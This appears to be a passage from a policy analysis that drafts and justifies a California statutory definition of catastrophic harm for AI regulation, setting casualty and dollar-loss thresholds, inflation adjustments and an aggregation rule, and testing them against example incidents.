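A California statute could define a harm as catastrophic if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, causes covered losses of more than $700 million, or kills or seriously injures more than 25 people and causes covered losses of more than $350 million. A serious injury would be a physical injury or illness that requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Covered losses would be the cost of repairing or replacing damaged property, the value of stolen money and property, and income lost within 30 days because the incident put property or a computer system out of use. They would exclude medical costs, any value placed on life, and falls in the market price of an asset. Acts that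 one person, group or AI system carries out under a common plan would count as one incident. Each January 1, the Department of Technology would adjust the original dollar amounts by the total change in the California Consumer Price Index since the law took effect, using the most recent index available, then round them to the nearest $10 million and publish them. Every five years, it would review all the numbers together and recommend any changes to the Legislature, with reasons. The figure of 50 people covers an attack on the scale of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, and $700 million is close to the value of 50 deaths under the U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance for 2025, which is $710 million. The dollar figure includes no premium for deaths that occur together, because most surveys do not support one. Serious injuries count equally with deaths so that the law covers attacks whose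 victims survive. The figures decide when duties begin and are not meant as a statement of what a life is worth.

The 48-hour test resembles the one in federal rules on reporting air accidents. Paragraph (d) restores some of what SB 53 lost when legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", so the 10,000 frauds of $100,000 each would count as one incident with $1 billion in losses. Paragraph (c) would also cover the card outage.

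The clause still wouldn't cover the theft of $500 million from five million mobile-money accounts. A lower dollar threshold would cover it, as would a separate count of people who lose their homes or most of their savings. The drafter would have to set a threshold for that count, perhaps 100,000 people, and justify it too.
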